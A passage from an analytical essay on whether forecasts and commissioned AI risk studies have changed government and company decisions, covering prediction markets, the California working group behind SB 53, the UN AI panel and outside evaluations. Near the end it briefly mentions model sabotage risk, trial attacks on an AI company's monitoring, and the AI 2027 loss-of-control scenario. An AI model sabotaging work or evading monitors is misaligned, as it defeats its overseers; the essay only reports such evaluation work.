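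Fifteen of the 25 supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. One supporter thought this would stop analysis from getting "politicized and cherry-picked" as it passed to more senior officials. Opponents expected analysts to comply only as a formality and to resent the forecasting tool.

### Was the product at fault?

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, thinks forecasters like these explanations because they put the blame on somebody else. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he writes that he often hears from leaders who are keen to set up a market or tournament, and nearly always advises them not to, so a lack of interest among leaders can't be the obstacle in those organisations.

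His main complaint is that a tournament is a game, and its players want questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a certain date. But the organisation wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. The more the organisers tailor the questions to the players, the less they learn about what matters to the organisation. A tournament also can't warn of a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

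Story adds that internal tournaments usually cost at least six figures and that most employees don't enjoy them. They do produce good information about people, however. He has never heard anyone mention the Good Judgment Project's forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters, and he would use tournaments mainly to find talented people, then ask them for their views in ordinary prose. He makes an exception for subjects where people have strong reasons to mislead, because a scoring system penalises them for doing so. AI risk may well be such a subject, given how much money and reputation depend on the answer.

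The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, makes a related argument in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026). The director, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, reports that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that don't bear on any decision. A minister's private office would probably send back advice containing a bare percentage as too technical. The director thinks numbers are most useful in meetings, where they can show that two people who both say "likely" have estimates 40 percentage points apart.

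Story also works with the Swift Centre, which offers the kind of explained forecast that both writers recommend, so they have something to gain from the argument. Still, the argument fits much of what the American officials said. One of them thought forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Samotin and colleagues counted such answers as a lack of interest among decision-makers, but could as easily have counted them as a defect in the forecasts. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the market was credible but not very salient.

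Another official said that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true when a precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking at either probability. But if a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million in damage, an official should take it at 40% but not at 20%, so the decision depends on the forecast. Forecasts are useful in this way only to officials who know roughly how high the probability must be for them to act, and few officials write that down.

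The forecasters' advantage may also be smaller than is often claimed. The best-known claim is that top amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written by two people who run a research consultancy, traces this claim to an unsourced leak to the *Washington Post*, and then to an unpublished study that gave a figure of 35%. The study used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than it used for the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead was 10%, which could have been due to chance.

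If those percentages refer to Brier scores, they are modest in practice. For an event that goes on to happen, a forecast of about 57% scores 10% better than a forecast of 55%, and a forecast of about 64% scores 35% better. However, the analysts in that study were taking part in a prediction market. The doubts about the study don't affect the separate finding that the agencies' market did better than their written reports, which is the finding that should have interested the agencies most.

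Crowds without access to secrets can also miss things that agencies see. In early December 2021, American intelligence agencies were calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable. According to IFP, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the risk above 50% until mid-February. But Metaculus users did better than a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. An agency would do best to use both crowd forecasts and its own analysis, as Samotin and colleagues recommend.

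### Cosmic Bazaar and the Czech pilot

Britain put a government office in charge of its forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. The platform opened in April 2020, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), and was run by the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which oversees standards of analysis across the British government. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used public information to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Arc Digital counted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, about 200 of whom took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters when the two programmes agreed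 to ask their members the same questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet.

Those joint questions closed at the start of 2024. The Swift Centre's director writes that Britain has since shut its internal forecasting market, presumably meaning Cosmic Bazaar. If so, the platform closed despite having an owner. The government never published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the platform changed any assessments.

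Britain also had a powerful official who liked forecasting, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. In a passage that IFP quotes, Story recalls Cummings saying that some of the most useful material he circulated during the pandemic was prose explaining how things worked, rather than forecasts, because it helped people think about what they could do. Even a champion of the kind the American interviewees wanted may therefore prefer explanations to numerical forecasts.

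The Czech pilot dealt with Story's complaint about irrelevant questions by letting the users choose them. From October 2022 to March 2023, Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran a 54-question tournament with Metaculus. It developed almost all of the questions with 16 public institutions and ministry departments, in a fairly full form of co-production. Each one named the topics most useful to it, attended a workshop to turn them into precise questions, and later received a report with the forecasts and the reasons behind them.

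A few of the partners acted on their reports. One report concerned the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people are behind on debts. For another, the Slovak finance ministry asked about unlikely but serious outcomes for the European economy, to check its own judgement. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their longer-term work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. Even among the promising contacts, only about a quarter stayed with the process to the end.

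That is a better record than the American market's, relative to the effort, though the organisers are judging their own project. The project also took a lot of work. Czech Priorities held several meetings with each partner before asking any questions and another after delivering the report, and sometimes drafted the emails in which officials told colleagues about the results. Partners who had picked a topic because it was generally useful, or because a forecast might support their argument, seldom used the answer. Officials often needed answers to long-term, obscure questions, which forecasters disliked. The number of forecasters taking part each week fell from about 160 to about 40.

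The team's most impressive example came from outside the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine, its forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. Czech Priorities turned the estimate into scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 people, which it used in a study with a research company on how to integrate the refugees. Widely quoted estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, but more than 430,000 people came. Several ministries used the study to plan housing, school and job support. The ministries might have changed their plans anyway as the refugees arrived, but preparing for 300,000 people instead of 50,000 requires different plans from the first week.

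The ministries had received the forecast as part of a study about a problem they were already working on. Czech Priorities came to recommend that, until officials start asking for forecasts themselves, forecasters generally do the same and put their numbers into analysis that officials have already commissioned.

The Czech forecasters are still active. The page of their expert team, Metaculus' *Odborný Predikční Tým*, has questions running to June 2027, including one on whether a Czech grocery company will announce plans to sell shares. Recent questions have mostly attracted four to eleven forecasters each. The page does not show which questions, if any, a ministry requested.

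### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Officials usually want to know what will happen if they do something. Conditional forecasts give the probability of an outcome with and without a particular policy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, specialises in them. FRI's chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that they are often the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers, who might ask, for example, how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

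Tournament forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose a government is considering a law that requires outside testing of AI models before release, and wants to know how the law would affect the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next two years. Forecasters think there is a 50% chance that the next models will be very good at hacking. If they are, the government will probably get frightened and pass the law. The law would cut the risk by a quarter whether or not the models are very good at hacking.

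| | Models very good at hacking | Models not very good at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack without the law | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of an attack with the law | 15% | 3% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, 50 have dangerous models and 50 don't. The law passes in 40 of the futures with dangerous models and 10 of those without. Attacks occur in 15% of the 40 and 3% of the 10, which comes to 6.3 out of 50, or 12.6%. In the 50 futures where the law doesn't pass, only 10 have dangerous models, and attacks occur in 3.6 of the 50, or 7.2%. Honest forecasters who knew these odds would therefore report a 12.6% chance of an attack if the law passes and 7.2% if it doesn't.

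The law makes attacks less likely, and the forecast is higher with the law only because governments tend to pass such laws when they are already in danger. An official who took the two conditional forecasts at face value could easily conclude that the law causes attacks, and would then reject it. The official needs to know what would happen if the government passed the law whatever the models turned out to be like. The chance of an attack would then be 9%, the average of 15% and 3%, against 12% if the government never passed it. If an attack would cost 1,000 units and the law costs 20, the law prevents an average of 30 units of damage and is worth having.

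Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving separate answers for dangerous and safe models, as in the table, but they have to think of every circumstance that might affect both the law and the attacks. Organisers could also ask forecasters to imagine that the government will decide by tossing a coin, which removes the link between the danger and the law. But no real government will decide that way, so nobody can score the forecast directly.

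Conditional forecasts of any kind are hard to score. If a forecaster predicts what will happen with a law and without it, only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because the government either passes the law or doesn't. A forecaster could have an excellent record on the policies that governments adopted and still be wrong about what would have happened without them. FRI's chief executive says that prediction markets have no good way to collect forecasts about the effects of policies. FRI instead pays experts and proven forecasters to answer such questions and give their reasons. Those reasons should help an official see whether a forecaster has confused cause with coincidence, but this approach gives up some of the simple accountability that made tournaments attractive.

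### Have forecasts about AI changed any decisions?

FRI's chief executive says that its work has informed decisions on AI companies' safety frameworks. The institute has also advised senior American national security officials and presented to CAISI, the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department. One reader replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same way anyway. Outsiders cannot show otherwise, because nearly all the details are confidential.

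The clearest public example of a tournament influencing a decision involves a charitable funder. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants predicted that AI models would soon get nearly full marks on most existing tests of ability. Their forecasts also suggested that progress on those tests had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later invited proposals for better tests. It told FRI that the tournament had played a part in the decision, and cited it in the public announcement. This is relatively good evidence of influence because it comes from the people who made the decision. But the funder also commissions research from FRI, so it was a friendlier audience than most governments or companies.

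These claims respond to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold. It estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity where it does most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. FRI's chief executive answers that FRI has shown its confidential case studies to its funders. Another forecasting researcher said in the same discussion that the great majority of organisations interested in forecasts won't do anything substantive with them. She knew of no randomized trial that had measured how forecasts affect decisions, though she was working on one.

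Accuracy is a more serious problem for AI forecasts than it was for the intelligence market. FRI's chief executive admits that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. A government that had followed their forecasts might have prepared too slowly. FRI is now using its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, to find out who has been forecasting AI well. Until FRI knows, officials have some reason not to defer to the average forecast.

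The Swift Centre has tried putting AI forecasts into a form that officials can use. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a contest in which entrants used the centre's forecasts for five scenarios, including autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on jobs, to write advice in a four-page government template. The organisers had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The format is sensible, but a contest doesn't guarantee that any official has asked for the advice.

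*AI 2027*, perhaps the most widely known AI forecast, is a month-by-month story of how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. A small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published it in April 2025. It became the basis of popular YouTube videos, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. His remark is evidence that the forecast reached the top of the American government, but not that it changed any of his decisions.

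*AI 2027* explained why one event would lead to another, which the American officials had found lacking in the prediction market. One official had told Samotin and colleagues that a few anecdotes about successful forecasts would do more to get analysts using the tools than any rigorous study of accuracy. But adding detail to a story makes it more convincing and less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening. Readers who remember the plot may think it far more likely than that, or may dismiss the general warning when one of the steps turns out wrong.

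Companies also make their own forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027, and FRI's chief executive says this prediction informs much of the company's work and policy outreach. Because Amodei already ran the company, his forecast didn't need a transition partner to influence its decisions.

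## What became of the AI risk studies that governments commissioned?

A government that commissions a study has already shown some interest in the subject, an advantage the American forecasters could not count on. Between 2018 and 2025, governments commissioned five prominent studies of AI and its risks. The commission that advised Congress and the expert group that advised California's governor both clearly influenced legislation. The effects of the other three are much harder to find.

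| Study | Who asked | Decision open at the time | Recommendations | Who had to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Congress | What to put in the yearly defence acts | Many, some drafted as legal text | Congress, the Pentagon, the White House | Provisions in several acts |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | US State Department | None in particular | A detailed plan | Congress and other departments | No new agency or licensing law |
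| California working group, 2025 | The governor | What to pass after a veto | Broad principles | Legislature and governor | SB 53, a state law on advanced AI |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Governments at a 2023 summit | None in particular | None | Any government | Some lawmakers reportedly used its categories |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | UN General Assembly | What governments would discuss in Geneva | None | UN member states | An 18-page summary and another meeting in 2027 |

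### A commission that wrote for Congress

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act it passed in 2018. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) described the commission's job as evaluating AI and addressing ethics, international law and data sharing in its military and security uses. The 15 members came from government, universities and companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle. Leaders of six congressional committees, from both parties, chose 12 of them. The commission was therefore only partly an outside assessor, because many of the people it would advise had chosen most of its members.

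In July 2020, more than seven months before its final report, the commission sent the president and Congress 35 recommendations (Defense Daily, *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*). In its memo, NSCAI (2020) wrote that many of its ideas would need "consensus building and hard policy engineering". It also drafted some proposals as legislation, so that a committee could add them to a bill with little extra work.

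After delivering its final report in March 2021, the commission stayed open for six more months to work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon's AI centre. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* that commissioners would concentrate on getting particular proposals into the next defence act. The act was a good target. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills that Congress takes up every year. Most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has been passed as part of it, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

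It is hard to say how many of the recommendations became law. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article, says, citing Wired magazine, that they went into more than 190 laws in 2021. This can't be right as worded, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year on all subjects. The figure may refer to separate provisions, or to proposals in bills that had not passed. The article also came out before Congress had finished the defence act that the commission spent its last months on.

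Even a sound count of enacted recommendations would mix strong measures with weak ones. For example, the commission wanted senior defence and intelligence officials to run a steering committee on emerging technology. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* reports that Congress permitted the defence secretary to set up such a committee but did not require it. The count would probably include this recommendation whether or not the committee ever met.

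Congress did follow up on the commission's recommendations to the Pentagon. The defence act for 2022 required reports and briefings on what the department was doing about them and how much money each activity was getting, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. The Pentagon could still reject a proposal, but the reporting requirement would have made it harder to forget one.

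Some of the commission's larger proposals were less successful. It wanted a new national academy to train technologists for government, but founding a university is much harder than adding a clause to a bill that passes every year, and Congress did not create the academy in that act.

### A plan for a department that couldn't carry it out

In late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department hired Gladstone AI to study the risks of advanced AI. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, the firm interviewed more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries.

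In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed introducing controls in stages. The government would start with interim safeguards, including export controls, while it built up its own expertise. Congress would then create a regulatory agency with legal authority over advanced AI, and the United States would try to extend the arrangement to other countries. They wanted several overlapping controls so that the arrangement would survive the failure of any one of them (quoted in Claims Journal, 2024). They compared options partly by "breakout" time, the time needed to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. A control that lengthens this time gives a government longer to notice a dangerous project and respond.

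According to a notice at the front of the plan, Gladstone produced it for the State Department's review, and its contents do not reflect the views of the department or the government. Contractors' reports often carry such notices, so this one doesn't show that officials disagreed with the plan. But it allowed the department to pay for the plan and publish no reply without having to explain itself.

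State Department officials could not have carried out most of Gladstone's plan even if they had fully supported it. Only Congress can create a regulatory agency, and the Commerce Department runs most of the controls on exporting computer chips. The plan also came out late, on 11 March 2024, more than four months after President Biden signed his main executive order on AI in October 2023. That order had already settled, for the time being, how much the administration would ask of AI developers.

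The US government has not created the kind of agency Gladstone wanted. In his June 2026 order on advanced AI, President Trump asked developers to give the government early access to their models voluntarily, and expressly disclaimed any licensing or approval regime (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The same paper mentions that the government held up the release of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, which was closer to the kind of control Gladstone had in mind. But a different administration made that decision, more than two years after the report, and there is no public sign that anyone involved was following Gladstone's plan. The report proposed so many measures that governments were likely to try some of them eventually, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the report influenced the decision.

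### From a veto to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster before acting, but he objected to rules not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

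Newsom then asked a group of experts for that analysis. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. According to Senator Wiener's office, the group was asked to help California develop "workable guardrails". Few outside assessors are told so clearly what a decision-maker thinks is missing, and Newsom had the power to block the next bill.

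The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final report on 17 June. The report offered principles for legislation, based partly on case studies, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was already going through the legislature, and he rewrote it after the report came out. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

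| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should tell the public more about their safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework and information about new models |
| The law should protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | It protects employees who work on serious risks |
| Developers should report harmful incidents, and others should be able to report them too | Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the public can submit reports |
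| Outsiders should test models, with legal protection for researchers who do so in good faith | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but need not use any |
| The law should not rely on one measure, such as computing power, to decide whom it covers | It uses computing power, and adds annual revenue for the heaviest duties |

California's SB 53 includes much of what Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favoured in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". It also calls the bill very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047. The bill follows the report least closely on outside testing. A July version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this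 requirement before the final vote.

The table makes the report look more influential than it was. Wiener announced whistleblower protections for SB 53 at the end of February 2025, about three weeks before the group published its draft. SB 1047 had also included provisions for safety plans, incident reports and audits, so Wiener didn't need the group to suggest any of these measures. The group more likely influenced which parts of SB 1047 came back, and gave Newsom a reason to accept them.

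That reason may have mattered a great deal. Newsom had vetoed one AI safety bill, but he could sign another without admitting a mistake because the second came with the evidence he had asked for. This was partly symbolic use, since the report helped him justify the decision, but the report also influenced the decision if he would not have signed without it. The new bill also required much less of companies, and in July 2025 the US Senate had voted overwhelmingly against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI. Because the narrower bill and the report arrived together, it's impossible to tell whether Newsom would have signed the same bill without the report.

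### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

The governments that met at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023 wanted something like a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The result was the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had more than 100 contributors. Advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU took part, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments do not approve the text, as they do for IPCC reports.

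The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It does describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about new risks and how to reduce them comes in slowly. As Wiggin explains, policymakers can act soon on limited evidence and perhaps hold back useful technology, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

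Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A testing rule would cost 20 units and prevent all the harm. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and can adopt the rule only if needed, but a dangerous model would do 100 units of damage in the meantime. Acting now costs 20 units. Waiting costs 12 on average, because there is a 10% chance of losing 120 units (100 in damage and 20 for the rule), so the government should wait. If the year's damage would instead be 250 units, waiting costs 27 on average and the government should act now. The two options cost the same when the damage is 180 units.

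The chance of danger was 10% in both cases, so an official who knows only how likely a risk is cannot tell whether to wait. The official also needs to know how much harm could happen before the evidence improves. Scientists can estimate that harm without recommending anything, and the estimate would probably be more useful to a minister than another reminder that the evidence is incomplete.

AI also improves so quickly that even a careful yearly report published in February may be out of date by the following January. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks get about three to eight times longer in a year.

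There are a few signs that lawmakers have used the report. In their summary of a July 2026 meeting on AI policy hosted by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner and colleagues write that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53 draw on both the California report and the International AI Safety Report. Participants also said that the international report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law.

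If so, the report has had some conceptual use in two very different political systems, which is impressive given that it makes no recommendations. The evidence is thin, though. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, and the summary doesn't quote the Chinese provisions. Misuse and malfunction are also fairly obvious categories for the dangers of any machine, so legal drafters could have arrived at them without the report. Stronger evidence would be an official record, such as a committee paper or a minister's statement, that names the report and describes what changed because of it.

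AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that he wants to give decision-makers "the rigorous evidence needed to steer AI" towards a safe future. He did not name a decision he hoped they would make, so it is almost impossible to show that they ignored the safety report, and almost as hard to credit it with a success.

### What the Geneva dialogue did with the UN panel's report

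In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments would discuss how to govern the technology. According to the United Nations, it did so by consensus, but early in 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States opposed. Two Americans sit on the panel, but like all its members, they serve in a personal capacity.

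The vote passed by a wide margin, but the opposition of the United States mattered more. The panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A finding could persuade all 117 governments that voted in favour and still have little effect on how companies build the most advanced models if the American government was unwilling to consider it.

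The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, and that no reliable methods existed for controlling highly autonomous systems. It described the institutions that should provide independent risk assessments as embryonic, and found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also repeated the evidence dilemma, which is unsurprising because Bengio is one of its two chairs. He helped to lead both of the big international reports, so their agreement is not fully independent.

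The chairs thought policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work, so they made none. But the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In Geneva a few days later, he called for a pledge on child safety, controls on autonomous weapons and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. This division of labour is reasonable because governments can reject his proposals without rejecting the science.

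Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It was unlikely to produce a decision. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum with no binding outputs. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

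Governments had also formed their priorities before they saw the report. The organisers had consulted them and others for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A report that came out five days before the meeting could hardly have changed positions that officials had already cleared with their ministries.

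In September, the two ambassadors who had chaired the dialogue published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw governments and others beginning to agree: AI has great promise as well as risks; countries differ widely in their ability to develop and govern it; everybody must protect human rights, especially children's; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

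The panel's main warning, that safeguards are falling behind, is not one of the four. The summary reflects the panel's view that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it, but governments had already put capacity first in the consultations, before the panel published anything. This looks like selective uptake, in which officials adopt the findings that suit what they already wanted.

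Even the agreement on human rights was fragile. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The paper identifies universal access to AI as the one recurring theme that might lead to real commitments. It finds very little about where governments might prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace and security.

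Some participants in the Brookings meeting were more positive, and thought the panel had given the UN a way of talking about AI that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract. Both could be right, because a change in how diplomats describe a problem would not show up in a consensus text within two months.

The chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have a harder job. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The panel's next annual report is due in time for that meeting. If it comes out months ahead, delegations could use it to prepare their positions, but if it comes out the week before, they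 will probably treat it much as they treated this one.

### Why the results differed

Precision alone explains little about whether governments adopt a study's recommendations. Gladstone's plan was precise but was not adopted, while the California group offered general principles and a law followed within four months. General principles were enough because Wiener and his staff drafted the law. Precision probably matters most when nobody else will do the drafting, as with the national security commission, which supplied legal text.

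Both of the studies that influenced laws benefited from a bill that could carry their proposals. The commission aimed at a defence act that Congress was certain to pass, and the working group reported while SB 53 was halfway through the legislature. Gladstone had a similar opportunity, because it published in March 2024, when Congress was starting work on that year's defence act, and any member could have proposed parts of its plan as amendments. Such a bill is of little use to an assessor unless someone is willing to add the proposals to it.

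The sponsor's power to act on the advice seems to matter more. Congress could enact the advice it requested from the commission, and Newsom could sign or veto any legislation that followed the advice he requested from the working group. The State Department could do little with Gladstone's advice, and the General Assembly cannot make its members regulate anything. The American intelligence market also fits this pattern, since it lost its funding when no agency wanted to run it.

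But the decision to commission a study may show that the sponsor was going to act anyway. Newsom had just vetoed a popular bill and had good reason to want another one he could sign. Congress created the commission because many members already worried about falling behind China in military AI. Similarly, the British government had already promised to review its climate target when the IPCC published the report that supposedly prompted the review.

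The defence acts offer a rough check on this. The act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, more than four years after the commission closed. Basumallik and colleagues note that many of them aim to speed up the military's use of AI. Congress evidently didn't need a commission to keep writing such provisions, so it would probably have passed some in 2021 without one. The commission may still have changed which ones Congress passed, and its former members and staff may have continued to influence later acts. The commission also had an easier task than Gladstone, because it was telling a Congress that wanted to compete with China how to do so. Gladstone was asking politicians to restrain an American industry, and even a powerful sponsor might not have saved its plan.

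The political climate therefore explains a good deal about whether governments acted at all. Sponsors and open slots better explain details such as why California's law took the form it did and why it passed in 2025. The evidence isn't enough to separate these causes much further, because there are only five studies and the two successful ones had nearly every advantage at once.

### The case for reports that don't recommend

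It would be unfair to judge the two international reports only by the laws that followed them. Their defenders expect them to work slowly, by getting governments to describe the same problem in the same words. This is conceptual use, which Weiss thought was how most research affects policy. The IPCC's reports took decades to become the accepted account of climate science in international negotiations, and the UN panel on AI first met in March 2026.

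There are also good reasons for such a panel not to give advice. Its members come from about 38 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and they broadly agreed on a description of the risks. They would surely have found it much harder to agree on a licensing law. Recommendations would also have given governments that disliked them an excuse to dismiss the evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that bodies like this depend on a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

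The evidence dilemma counts against this defence. If decisive evidence may come too late, so may an agreed vocabulary that takes 20 years to spread. Slow influence is also convenient to claim, because nobody can disprove it in the first few years.

A better defence is that others can turn the evidence into advice. Britain's Climate Change Committee did this with the IPCC's findings on 1.5 °C, and the California group similarly drew on the International AI Safety Report for its own proposals. A state or national body can recommend things that an international panel can't, because it advises one government and knows which bills that government is considering. Most countries have no such body for AI, and they would probably struggle to staff one, since the panel found that they lack the expertise to assess advanced models.

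The panel could also go further without breaking its own rule. It plans a short report on how well existing AI rules and policies work, which it says governments rarely have good measurements of. In 2014, governments cut much of the IPCC's assessment of climate agreements from its summary because the findings touched on their own negotiations. Governments can't cut the UN panel's findings in this way, because its members have full discretion over what they publish. If the panel found that one kind of testing rule had caught dangerous models and another had only produced paperwork, ministers could see which one to copy without a recommendation.

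## When have outside assessments changed what an AI company did?

An AI company can act on an outside assessment much faster than a government can, because it needs no law or treaty to retrain a model or postpone a launch. Outsiders have persuaded companies to rewrite documents, improve experiments and repair security systems. But there seems to be no public case of an outsider's advice alone delaying or stopping a release.

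Until recently, AI companies gave outsiders few chances to assess risk. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, published a post called *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. That title is now out of date. METR's *Updates* list no review of a company's risk claims before October 2025, but the entries for 2026 include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

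More access gives evaluators more opportunities to change something, and the record now has at least one reasonable example of most kinds of change.

| Effect, smallest first | Clearest case | What changed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Anthropic planned revisions to its text | METR still found the evidence inadequate |
| Methods | Review of gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI changed its tests and its hostile retraining | No sign that the release depended on it |
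| Safeguards | Trial attacks on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that mattered most | METR has not checked the fixes |
| Version released | Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic might never have released the early one |
| Release delayed or stopped | None found | | |

### Wording: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

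In 2025 Anthropic began asking METR to review its written arguments that the risks from its models were low. The first argument concerned sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic thought this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described the exercise as practice for obligations its safety framework might later impose. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it intended to keep private.

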